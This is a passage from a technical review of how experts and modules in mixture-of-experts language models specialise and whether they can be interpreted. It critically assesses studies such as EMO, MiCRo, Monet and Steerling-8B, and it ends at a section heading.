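A label might describe the text on which an expert is active but not what the expert adds to the prediction. To check this, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts at random, ten in each of three layers, and had Gemini write 20 new sentences for each expert from its label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

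They then ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which here means each expert's direct effect on the target's score at the trigger. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run 80% of the time.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is automatically in the top eight. If loads were even, an expert picked at random would fail to run on 87.5% of tokens, so a rate of 80% is about what chance would give. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence is better evidence. The experts ran consistently on sentences written from their own labels, so the labels do predict when an expert runs, at least on clear examples.

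The paper calls this causal attribution, but the test does not remove or alter any expert. The measure also leaves out indirect effects through later layers, and much of the model comes after two of the three layers tested (4 and 9). Other experts might compensate if a labelled one were missing. In a closing note on risks, Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations and treat the labels as tentative.

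### Narrow tasks or broad subjects

They also tried to measure specialisation without relying on Gemini's labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into anything from 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar words. For each expert, they then compared the clusters that its output promotes with the average for its layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

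Here p is the expert's share of a cluster and q is the layer's. The score is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they have nothing in common. Scores rose steeply in the last layers and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers take this as support for the view that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

However, using finer clusters raises this measure almost automatically. Suppose half of the words an expert promotes are scientific, and so are half of the layer's. With two clusters, science and everything else, the divergence is 0. If all the expert's scientific words concern chemistry, while the layer's divide equally between chemistry and biology, splitting the science cluster into those two subjects raises the divergence to 0.16. Splitting a cluster can never lower the divergence. The study's finer clusters are not exact subdivisions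 of its coarser ones, but the same tendency applies. The rise with depth is more convincing because every layer has the same number of clusters, although the logit lens also works better in late layers.

### Experts with several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They argue for superposed specialisation, in which an expert's topics have little to do with each other, rather than belonging to one field such as medicine, as anatomy and surgery do. The reason, as described earlier, is that topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. This is compatible with the geometric account of routing, since a router that sends similar tokens to the same expert can also send dissimilar ones there.

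To test the idea, they looked for the concepts that cause the router to pick an expert, using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. An expert runs if its score exceeds a threshold set by its competitors:

margin = expert's score − k-th highest score among the other experts

If an expert scores 2.0 and the threshold is 1.7, the margin is 0.3. A feature that adds 0.5 to the margin is decisive, because the expert would not run without it. The researchers estimated each feature's contribution from the gradient of the margin and favoured features that contribute more when the expert runs than when it does not.

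They took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single coherent topic should have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were assigned to clusters at random, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average (50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰)). At the deepest layer tested in each model, each expert's features occupied an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

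These averages are closer to random than to a single topic, but a single cluster out of 50 is a strict standard for coherence. A medical expert could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If two experts depend on the same features, one expert's list has to include weaker features instead, which may be less closely related. The experiment does rule out one tidy topic per expert, but it is less certain how mixed each expert's topics are.

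A second check used ten million tokens from 16 sources, such as GitHub and arXiv, and asked whether experts in gpt-oss-20b favour particular sources. For each pair of expert and source, the researchers calculated

preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

Some experts strongly favoured one source, but most values were near 1. This is evidence against experts specialising in broad fields such as law or programming. It is weaker evidence against experts specialising in narrow tasks, because an expert in commas, for example, would be useful on every source.

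### Describing the whole collection

If an expert has several functions, a description should list them. Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, takes the 45 highest-ranked features for each expert. For each feature, a language model receives text in which the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. It then combines the results into one description. The description of one gpt-oss-20b expert covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

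To score a description, a second language model uses it to predict whether the expert runs on new text. On this test, RouterInterp averaged 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. The scoring model seems reasonably reliable, since on 150 examples it agreed with people 86% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Longer lists of features predict better, up to a point. Lengthening the list from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to the score. A long enough list could describe almost any behaviour, so a good score for a list would not show that the expert has a function in the ordinary sense.

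### Two scores for the same model

The scores for OLMoE, above 0.8 for most experts in one study and 0.60 on average in the other, come from very different tests.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to write the description | 20 chosen at random from the expert's 40 strongest contributions | Text for 45 features, with and without the expert running |
| Positive test examples | 10 more from the same top 40 | 15 in which the expert runs on any token |
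| Negative test examples | 10 in which other experts were active | 85 in which the expert never runs |
| Score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

F₁ depends heavily on the share of positive examples. If that share is p, always answering "yes" gives an F₁ of 2p/(1 + p), which explains the last row. The share also affects the score of a useful description. Suppose a description accepts 90% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. With 10 of each, it accepts 9 positives and 2 negatives, for an F₁ of 0.86. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it accepts 13.5 and 17, and the F₁ falls to 0.59. The same description could therefore produce both studies' scores. Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because an expert in these models runs on about an eighth of all tokens, so their test is closer to ordinary use.

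They also ran the other group's labelling method on their own test, which allows a fairer comparison. The labels averaged 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. For OLMoE, this was worse than listing the 100 tokens that most often occur with each expert (0.34). About 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow, the same fault as in the failures described above. The two studies also gave the scoring model different instructions, with one accepting a rough fit and the other requiring a specific match in context.

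The labels are therefore poor predictors of when an expert runs, but they were written to describe where it contributes most. An expert might add long vectors in patent documents and short ones in a dozen other settings. The label "patents" would then describe its largest contributions, while the list would describe its use. Which description is more informative depends on how much of the expert's total effect comes from its largest contributions, since a small contribution repeated over a quarter of a million tokens may still be important.

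The neuron results are also consistent with superposed specialisation, since an expert can represent each feature cleanly and still receive an odd mixture of features.

### The standing committee

Both groups looked for differences between experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, instead looked for experts that all subjects share. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into nine domains such as mathematics, physics, humanities and law. For each domain, they averaged the router weight that every expert received. They first selected experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts that run per token. From these, they kept the experts that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains.

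The resulting "standing committee" had two to five experts in the reported layers of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the router weight. The lowest share was 29.7%, for two experts in a middle layer of OLMoE. The top experts were also nearly the same across domains, with an average overlap of about 0.87 in each model. Two sets of eight experts that share seven would score 0.78.

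Most of this analysis, however, used the router weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words whatever the subject, and the near-identical routing in gpt-oss-20b came largely from similar formatting tokens. If OLMoE spreads ordinary text roughly evenly across its 64 experts, two of them could hardly take 30% of the weight everywhere. The committee may therefore consist largely of experts that prepare the answer to a multiple-choice question. A supplementary analysis used web text, but the figures above all come from MMLU.

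In a separate case study of individual tokens, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and that the remaining experts supply knowledge. The evidence for syntax is plausible, but sending the word "suppose" to an expert does not show that the expert reasons.

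They also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers reported in the main text, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases. These experts clearly matter, but committees hold 61 to 71% of the router weight in the DeepSeek layers they list, and removing that much from a layer might do similar damage whatever the experts' roles. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing random experts or others used equally often.

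Committee membership also depends on how many experts run. Reducing the number in OLMoE from eight to six left only 39% of the original members in the committee, and reducing it to four left 17%. The paper suggests that load-balancing losses work against a natural tendency to centralise, but it does not test this by training models.

### Neuron sets that cross expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons without first dividing them by expert. A neuron's contribution to one token is the product of its activation a, the expert's router weight w, and the vector v that the neuron adds to the output. Its importance for a domain combines these contributions over all the domain's tokens:

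importance = ‖v‖ · √(Σ (w·a)²)

They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Each subject except code appeared in two formats, free text and multiple choice. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group in every layer of six models. These sets overlapped far more within a group (58 to 74%) than between groups (15 to 24%). Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

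The sets of neurons cross expert boundaries but are concentrated in some experts. In OLMoE, the seven experts with the most selected neurons held 64% of a group's set on average, compared with 11% if the neurons were spread evenly. Neurons selected for only one group were also concentrated, with 13 to 23% of the experts holding 66 to 83% of them, depending on the model. On new text, the share of routing that went to those experts was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own group than for the others.

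In OLMoE, different kinds of text use partly different neurons inside the same expert, as one would expect if experts do several jobs. If only the routing differed, with each expert doing the same thing for whatever text it received, an expert's neurons would have the same ranking in every domain. If 30 of an expert's neurons were selected for mathematics and 20 for medicine, all 20 would be among the 30. Zhou and colleagues calculated that sets nested in this way would overlap by 40% between groups, but the actual overlap was 24%.

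Vocabulary explains some of the pattern, but not most of it. Only eight distinct tokens occurred in every text sample that OLMoE processed. When the comparison was limited to those tokens, the overlap rose from 24% to 48% between groups and from 74% to 86% within them. OLMoE thus uses more similar neurons across subjects when the word is the same, but context still makes a considerable difference.

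The format of the task also affects which neurons are selected. Sets for the same subject in free text and in multiple choice overlapped by only 35%, averaged over several set sizes, compared with 61% and 67% within each format, so calling one of these sets "medical neurons" leaves out much of what distinguishes it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. Removing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models, and removing either mathematics set reduced scores on school-level word problems to at most 1.1%. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any task, so the effect depends on which neurons are removed.

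The experiment does not show that the neurons are specific to code or mathematics, because the reported scores cover only tasks that match the removed set. The selected neurons are the largest contributors, and some are important for several domains, so removing them might also have damaged the model's other abilities. A better control would be to remove the mathematics neurons and test programming.

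Such scores can easily be misleading. Removing medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its accuracy on a medical test from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, and the removal changed which answer it gave most often without making it better at medicine.

### How far the neuron sets settle the dispute

Zhou and colleagues say that their findings reconcile the two sides. The findings do explain why measurements of routing can show a preference for certain experts in mathematics although no expert is devoted to it. The preferred experts contain more than their share of the neurons that mathematics uses, alongside neurons for other subjects.

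The disagreement about labels is on a finer scale, though. Nine broad groups of text are too coarse to distinguish an expert that closes LaTeX brackets from one that closes brackets, continues brand names and recognises injuries. The method also identifies neurons by the dataset that activates them, without describing what they compute. In OLMoE, a set at the 6.25% level has 4,096 neurons in each layer, and calling it "mathematics" identifies only the text those neurons matter for. The same is true of similar sets in dense models.

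Other evidence that experts have functions has the same limitation. Lasy and colleagues discuss studies in which removing a small set of experts switched a model's refusals on or off, or in which half the experts were enough for writing code. They argue that these results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. For example, an expert that runs often on Spanish text may still run mostly on other text.

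Removing one labelled expert at a time would be a more direct test. If the LaTeX expert has one narrow function, removing it should cause unclosed brackets and little else. If it has a dozen unrelated functions, removing it should also cause errors in text that has nothing to do with LaTeX. Researchers would have to test the model on far more than the labelled task to find those errors, and allow for other experts compensating for the missing one.

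## Training models so that modules match topics or functions

Ordinary training does little to stop an expert from learning many unrelated functions, because the loss rewards correct predictions and an even load across experts, regardless of which expert makes each prediction. Several groups have changed the training so that modules correspond to topics or functions from the start.

A module intended for a topic such as mathematics can succeed in three different senses. The model may still solve maths problems after researchers have deleted the other modules. Removing the module may damage mathematics and little else. Or researchers may understand how the module gets from a problem to an answer. None of these guarantees the others. For instance, the module may work alone, yet removing it may do no harm because another module can compensate. And even if removing it damages little besides mathematics,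 researchers may still not know how it solves problems.

### One pool of experts per document

The mildest change uses only the boundaries between documents. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) is based on the observation that the words of one document usually share a subject. An ordinary router chooses experts for each token separately, so one article can end up using nearly all of them. EMO's router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, then chooses each token's experts from that pool.

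Let pₜ(i) be the probability that the router gives expert i for token t. EMO averages these probabilities over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the rest are rescaled to add up to one:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), where j runs over the pool

Each token uses the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. Suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool holds two of them, and each token uses one.

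| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 2 would otherwise have gone to expert 4, but its probabilities are now 0.75 for expert 1 and 0.25 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 1. Over many documents, expert 1 receives whole texts on related subjects instead of scattered words.

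This conflicts with the usual way of balancing the load. Suppose a document spreads its tokens evenly over a pool of 32 experts out of 127. If the balance loss is computed on that document alone, it is 127/32, or about 4, when its minimum is 1. Training would then push the document's tokens out to all 127 experts, which the pool forbids. Wang and colleagues found that training became unstable under this conflict, so they count assignments over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues did. Each document can then keep to its own pool, as long as the documents together load the experts evenly.

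The size of the pool also matters. In shorter training runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts available but 33.6% with all of them, because it had adapted to one pool size. EMO therefore draws the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to 127. With that change, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

### What a quarter of the experts can do

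The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard mixture of experts of the same design on the same data.

To extract a subset of experts for physics, for example, the researchers run some physics questions through the model, average the router's probabilities for each expert, and delete all but the highest-ranked experts in each layer. They then test the remaining model on new physics questions. A single prompt can be enough to rank the experts if it includes a few worked examples.

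EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average when only 25% of its experts were kept, and about 3 points when 12.5% were kept. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. The difference is larger than it looks because guessing on MMLU gives 25%. The full standard model scores 42.4%, so losing 15 points would erase most of its 17.4-point lead over guessing.

The table gives MMLU scores for EMO and for a standard model that used document pools only in the last 50 billion tokens of training.

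| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools in the last phase only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Converting a model to a modular one late in training works surprisingly well, even though the conversion takes up less than 5% of the training. But the gap between late conversion and modular training from the start widens as more experts are removed, so the division into subjects is stronger when it develops from the beginning.

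Sample answers show the difference too. One problem was to calculate the yearly cost of four car washes a month at $15 each. EMO gave the correct answer, $720, with 32 experts. With 8 experts it stopped at $60, the cost of one month. The standard model gave $60 with 32 experts and meaningless strings of digits with 8.

Wang and colleagues tried Easy-EP, a more compute-intensive method of choosing experts, but the standard model's scores still fell sharply when it kept only a small subset of its experts. EMO did about equally well with either method. A better selection method didn't help the standard model, apparently because no small set of its experts contains its knowledge of physics.

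The abstract states that the full EMO model "matches standard MoE performance", which is slightly generous.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five text-generation benchmarks | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower on four of the five, so the pools do seem to reduce performance. The losses are small, and for many uses the memory saved would matter more.

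Subsets also do poorly when a task has no single subject. In the shorter runs, EMO subsets did worse on MMLU's "other" category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since a miscellaneous task would need experts from many groups. That is reasonable, but they also leave this category out of their averages, so the headline figures cover only tasks for which the method should work.

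### Topics in the routing record

EMO's routing is easier to interpret than a standard model's. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities, and had Claude Code describe each cluster. It described the standard model's clusters as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, and EMO's as health, news reporting, American politics, and film and book reviews.

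Part of this follows directly from the training, which pushes all the tokens of a document towards the same experts. But two separate articles about health share a pool even though nothing in the method forces them to. A larger test with 20 million documents in 24 human-labelled subjects supports this. For most pairs of subjects, the similarity in expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

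EMO has subsets of experts that work alone and a routing record that people can read as a list of topics, but removing a subset might not remove the model's ability in that subject. If 32 experts can do physics alone, the other 95 might still be able to do some. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restricting access to biomedical experts, but they did not test this.

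The record explains even less about how the model answers. A physics subset includes the shared expert and all the attention blocks of the full model, and none of these is divided by subject. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the record as an alarm, for instance if a maths question activates experts associated with creative writing. This could be useful, but finding out why the alarm went off would require explaining the hidden state that the router received, which attention and earlier layers had already shaped.

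### Four modules named after brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) present MiCRo, a design with four modules per layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They named the modules before training, whereas EMO's topics emerge during training and are named afterwards. Each module corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have mapped in the human brain. The social module, for example, is modelled on the regions that people use to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions.

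The researchers start with an ordinary pretrained model and make four copies of every layer, including its attention block. A router sends each token to one of the four copies in each layer. The copies are identical at first, and three stages of training make them differ.

The first stage trains each copy for its role, using 3,055 examples from 19 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, irony, and cause and effect. Most of the step-by-step answers come from OpenAI's o1 model, and GPT-4o then labels each sentence of an answer with one of the four roles. For example, a sentence containing arithmetic trains the logic module, and a sentence about what someone believes trains the social module.

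In the second stage, the researchers freeze everything except the routers and train them on the same examples, without the labels. The routers learn to choose the copy that predicts the next word well, which by then is usually the one trained on similar sentences.

The third stage trains the whole model on 939,000 general instructions, without labels or any other constraint to keep the modules in their roles. In the version built on Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens sent to each module hardly changed during this stage, although ordinary training could easily have undone the division. About 3,000 labelled examples, 0.3% of the number used in the third stage, were enough to establish a lasting division.

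The model also developed a routing pattern that nobody had specified. Early layers sent nearly all tokens to the language module, while later layers sent them to the module that suited the subject.

### What happens without the logic module

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed one module at a time. Scores on two mathematics tests fell substantially without the logic module but rose slightly without the social module, perhaps because the social module had been processing some tokens that the logic module would have handled better. Removing the language module lowered scores on almost every test. On BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, several modules contributed to the same task.

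This is evidence of selective removal, which EMO lacks, but it has the same weakness as the test on the standing committee. The router sends many of a maths problem's tokens to the logic module and few to the social one, so removing the logic module might do more damage regardless of what that module computes. None of the tests was devoted to social reasoning, so the evidence for the social module's role is weaker and comes mainly from sample conversations. In these, the model gave a logical but unsympathetic reply when only the language and logic modules remained.

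Models trained this way perform slightly worse than ordinary models. The table compares three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, all given the same additional training data. The model in the middle column has four copies of each layer, but the copies have no assigned roles.

| Test | Ordinary model | Four modules, no roles | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Minerva Math | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
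| MMLU | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| BBH | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

MiCRo scored lower than the ordinary model on seven of the paper's eight tests, both at this size and with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, although some of the gaps are within the margin of error. It also stores about four times as many layer weights as the ordinary model. At the larger size, it scored higher than the version with unnamed modules on six of the eight tests. Assigning roles to four large modules seems to work better than letting them specialize without assigned roles, but the ordinary model, which has no modules, usually did better than both.

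The paper also reports higher scores for MiCRo after removing its least relevant module. These scores come from whichever removal gave the best test result, so they somewhat overstate MiCRo's performance.

### Does a name make the explanation more faithful?

If an expert's role is named in advance, researchers don't have to guess it from the texts on which the expert is active. The name may still be wrong, so AlKhamissi and colleagues checked it in two ways that did not depend on their own labels.

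One test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had already rated for other purposes. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more probability the router gave the social module, with a correlation of 0.7. Ratings of grammar and plausibility correlated with the probability it gave the language module, but mostly in early layers.

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. As a second check, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran similar comparisons on their models and located the 10% of units that responded most selectively. Units that responded to demanding problems were mainly in the logic module, as expected. Units selective for language were in the language module in early layers but in the world-knowledge module in later ones. The test for reasoning about other minds did not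 clearly identify the social module, possibly because it used only 10 pairs of stimuli, compared with 240 for language.

So one of the three names passed without qualification. The names predict fairly well which tokens a module will receive, but less well where a particular ability is located.

This is roughly what one would expect, because GPT-4o's labels determined which sentences each module trained on but not what it should compute from them. Subramanian and colleagues' module networks became more faithful when training also supervised the intermediate outputs, and MiCRo has no equivalent supervision. The name "logic module" describes a set of training sentences well, but the computation inside the module is as obscure as in any other transformer. Each module can also attend to all earlier tokens, including those that other modules processed, so its input already contains the results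 of their computation.

Modules also do not always learn their assigned roles. In a variant where the four modules had separate feed-forward networks but shared their attention, the same three stages produced the intended division in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but not in the 3-billion-parameter one. A diagram would have given the modules the same names in both models, so the names alone would not have shown whether the division had occurred. Most mixture-of-experts models also share only the attention, so labels assigned to their experts in this way may be wrong too.

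Shukor and colleagues used a fixed split between image experts and text experts in their multimodal models. Those labels are true by definition, but, like "text weights", they describe only which tokens the experts process.

### A quarter of a million small experts

When a model has only four modules, each is bound to be broad. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) instead give each layer 262,144 experts, hoping that each expert will be small enough to represent one concept.

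Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so Monet builds them from halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and any lower half can join any upper half:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to lower half i, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to upper half j, and σ is a non-linear function. The 1,024 stored halves form 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. A second version, which performed better, splits each expert into left and right halves instead.

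The loss in performance is modest. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the better version with 4.1 billion parameters scored 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%.

Some experts seem to represent a single concept. One responds to the names of American states. Two others both respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so they are evidently sensitive to more than spelling. But the labels given to experts may be inaccurate. Park and colleagues call the "Bay Area" expert "Bay Areas", but in seven of its ten listed examples the word is "Water", as in "San Diego County Water Authority", so it may represent regional public bodies. They also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. For one that responds to "cartilage", it mostly described thin protective membranes.

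Monet's best evidence that its experts match topics comes from deleting them. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. By this rule, OLMoE had no specialised experts. In Monet, they deleted each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on all 14 subjects. The target subject's score fell by between 0.4 and 5.5 points, and no other subject's score changed by more than 2.4. The effect is clear for chemistry, which lost 5.5 points, but law lost only 0.8, which is no larger than many of the changes in non-target subjects.

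A version trained on computer code gave much stronger results, measured by the share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change for that language | Average change for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

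This is the most convincing case of selective removal among these designs, because the damage to the target is many times the damage elsewhere. Programming languages are probably easier to separate because they differ in vocabulary and punctuation, whereas questions about law and philosophy use mostly the same English.

Park and colleagues also removed experts whose use correlated with the toxicity of the text. Deleting 4.1% of experts cut the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77 and left average benchmark scores unchanged. Deleting 14.4% cut it to 0.56 and lowered the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%. More than half of such prompts could still produce something toxic, which means that much of this behaviour comes from outside the experts the method finds.

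A Monet expert should be easier to study than a large expert because it computes less. But the experts are not independent, since each shares one of its halves with 511 others. The expert for American states, for example, has the same lower or left half as hundreds of experts for other things. Explaining an expert therefore requires explaining how its two halves combine and why the router picked that pair. Each layer also has a quarter of a million experts, so even a list of their names would be too long for anyone to read.

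### Separate wiring without separate functions

All of these methods use some information about the content of the text, if only where one document ends. Another approach penalises the connections between parts of a network without specifying what each part should do. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) raised the hope that engineers could interpret the resulting clusters. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could.

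They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix W into clusters and measure how much of the weight stays inside them:

C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² (i and j in the same cluster) / Σ Wᵢⱼ² (all i and j)

If the squared weights add up to 10 and those within clusters to 9, C is 0.9. Ordinary networks come out badly on this measure. Even with a clustering algorithm choosing the best division it could find, an image classifier split into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, when a random split gives 0.5. Training for separation adds C to the objective:

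loss = prediction loss − λC

where λ sets how much separation counts. The researchers used four clusters and simply cut each layer into equal blocks.

The penalty separated the connections into clusters, but it did not separate the functions. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, every component became fully clustered and the model still solved the task. In the image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. As a control, Golechha and colleagues divided an ordinary network into arbitrary blocks, and those blocks also specialised in certain labels, so the penalty may not explain the truck result. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise by question type with or without the penalty, and the penalty lowered performance. In GPT-2, no single cluster could predict the right word in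 80% of cases.

The penalty did make the circuit for each label smaller. To find these circuits in the image classifier, the researchers deleted connections until only those needed for a given label remained. Without the penalty, the circuits had 61% more parameters on average. The missing links between clusters make up only 0.37% of the network, so they can't directly account for this difference. Training must have rearranged the computation into something more compact. A smaller circuit gives a researcher less to examine, but the researcher still has to work out what it does.

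Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suspect that their clusters are at the wrong scale. Another difficulty in a transformer is that the clusters exist within a weight matrix, and their outputs all go into the same residual stream, where the next layer can mix them again. Similarly, Béna and Goodman found that cutting most of the links between two networks was not enough to divide the work between them.

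### Named concepts just before the output

Researchers can also name what passes between modules instead of naming the modules themselves. In a concept bottleneck, a network must first express its input as a list of concepts that people have defined, then predict the answer from that list. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

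Their concept module lies between the transformer layers and the output matrix. A fixed list of concepts could never cover everything a language model needs, so part of the information passes through without a name. In outline, the score of a possible next word is

score = Σ (contribution of each named concept) + unnamed remainder

Suppose "orbit" has a score of 6, of which 4.1 might come from astronomy, 0.7 from mathematics and 1.2 from the remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the score. Because each concept is a direction that the model uses to produce its output, a simple edit can strengthen or suppress a concept.

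The names come from over 33,000 concepts that the researchers extracted from millions of documents. A separate model then labelled more than 1 trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, so "astronomy" in Steerling-8B roughly means text that the separate model would label as astronomy.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through named concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. If these trends continue, this part of a model would become easier to interpret as models grow, though people usually expect the opposite.

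Steerling-8B's exact sum is not unusual, since the score in any transformer splits exactly into contributions from its blocks. Its terms have names that people can understand, which is an advantage over "feed-forward block, layer 17". But like the block contributions, they give only the direct effect on the output, and the larger the remainder, the less of the answer the names cover.

Most of the computation also happens before the concept module, which has 4% of the parameters. If "orbit" scored higher because the astronomy concept was active, researchers have to look in the transformer layers below to find out why it was active. Steerling-8B makes this a little easier because it is a diffusion model, which learned to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. A missing word is a normal input for it, so researchers can mask a word in the prompt and measure the effect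 without the unnatural states that ablation can cause. This identifies the words that activated the concept, but researchers still have to trace the steps in between through ordinary layers, using the same tools as in any other model.

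## Modules trained separately and combined later

MiCRo's modules and Steerling-8B's concepts depend on labels that another model assigned to the training text. Developers can avoid such labels by training each module separately on its own dataset and joining them afterwards. They then know which texts each module learned from, but they have to make networks that never trained together work as one model.

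### Copies of one model

Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), in *MixtureKit*, describe Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022. Developers copy a base model several times, train each copy on a different part of the data, and combine the copies' predictions. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tested a version that weights each copy by how well it predicts the input:

wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ/τ)

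Lᵢ is the copy's loss on the input, and τ sets how strongly the best copy dominates. The score of a possible next word is the weighted sum of the copies' scores. If two copies have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and score a word 5 and 2, the total is 3.5 + 0.6 = 4.1. The copies exchange nothing inside the network, so the first copy's entire contribution to that word is 3.5. This makes it about as easy as it can be to attribute a score to a module, but each module is a complete language model and is as hard to explain as any other.

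Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, combines the copies into a single mixture-of-experts model. It uses their feed-forward blocks as the experts and averages their attention layers and embeddings. The original method then trains the whole model on all the datasets together. Every expert has then learned from every dataset, so the record of which data first trained each expert is no longer very informative.

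### FlexOlmo's shared anchor

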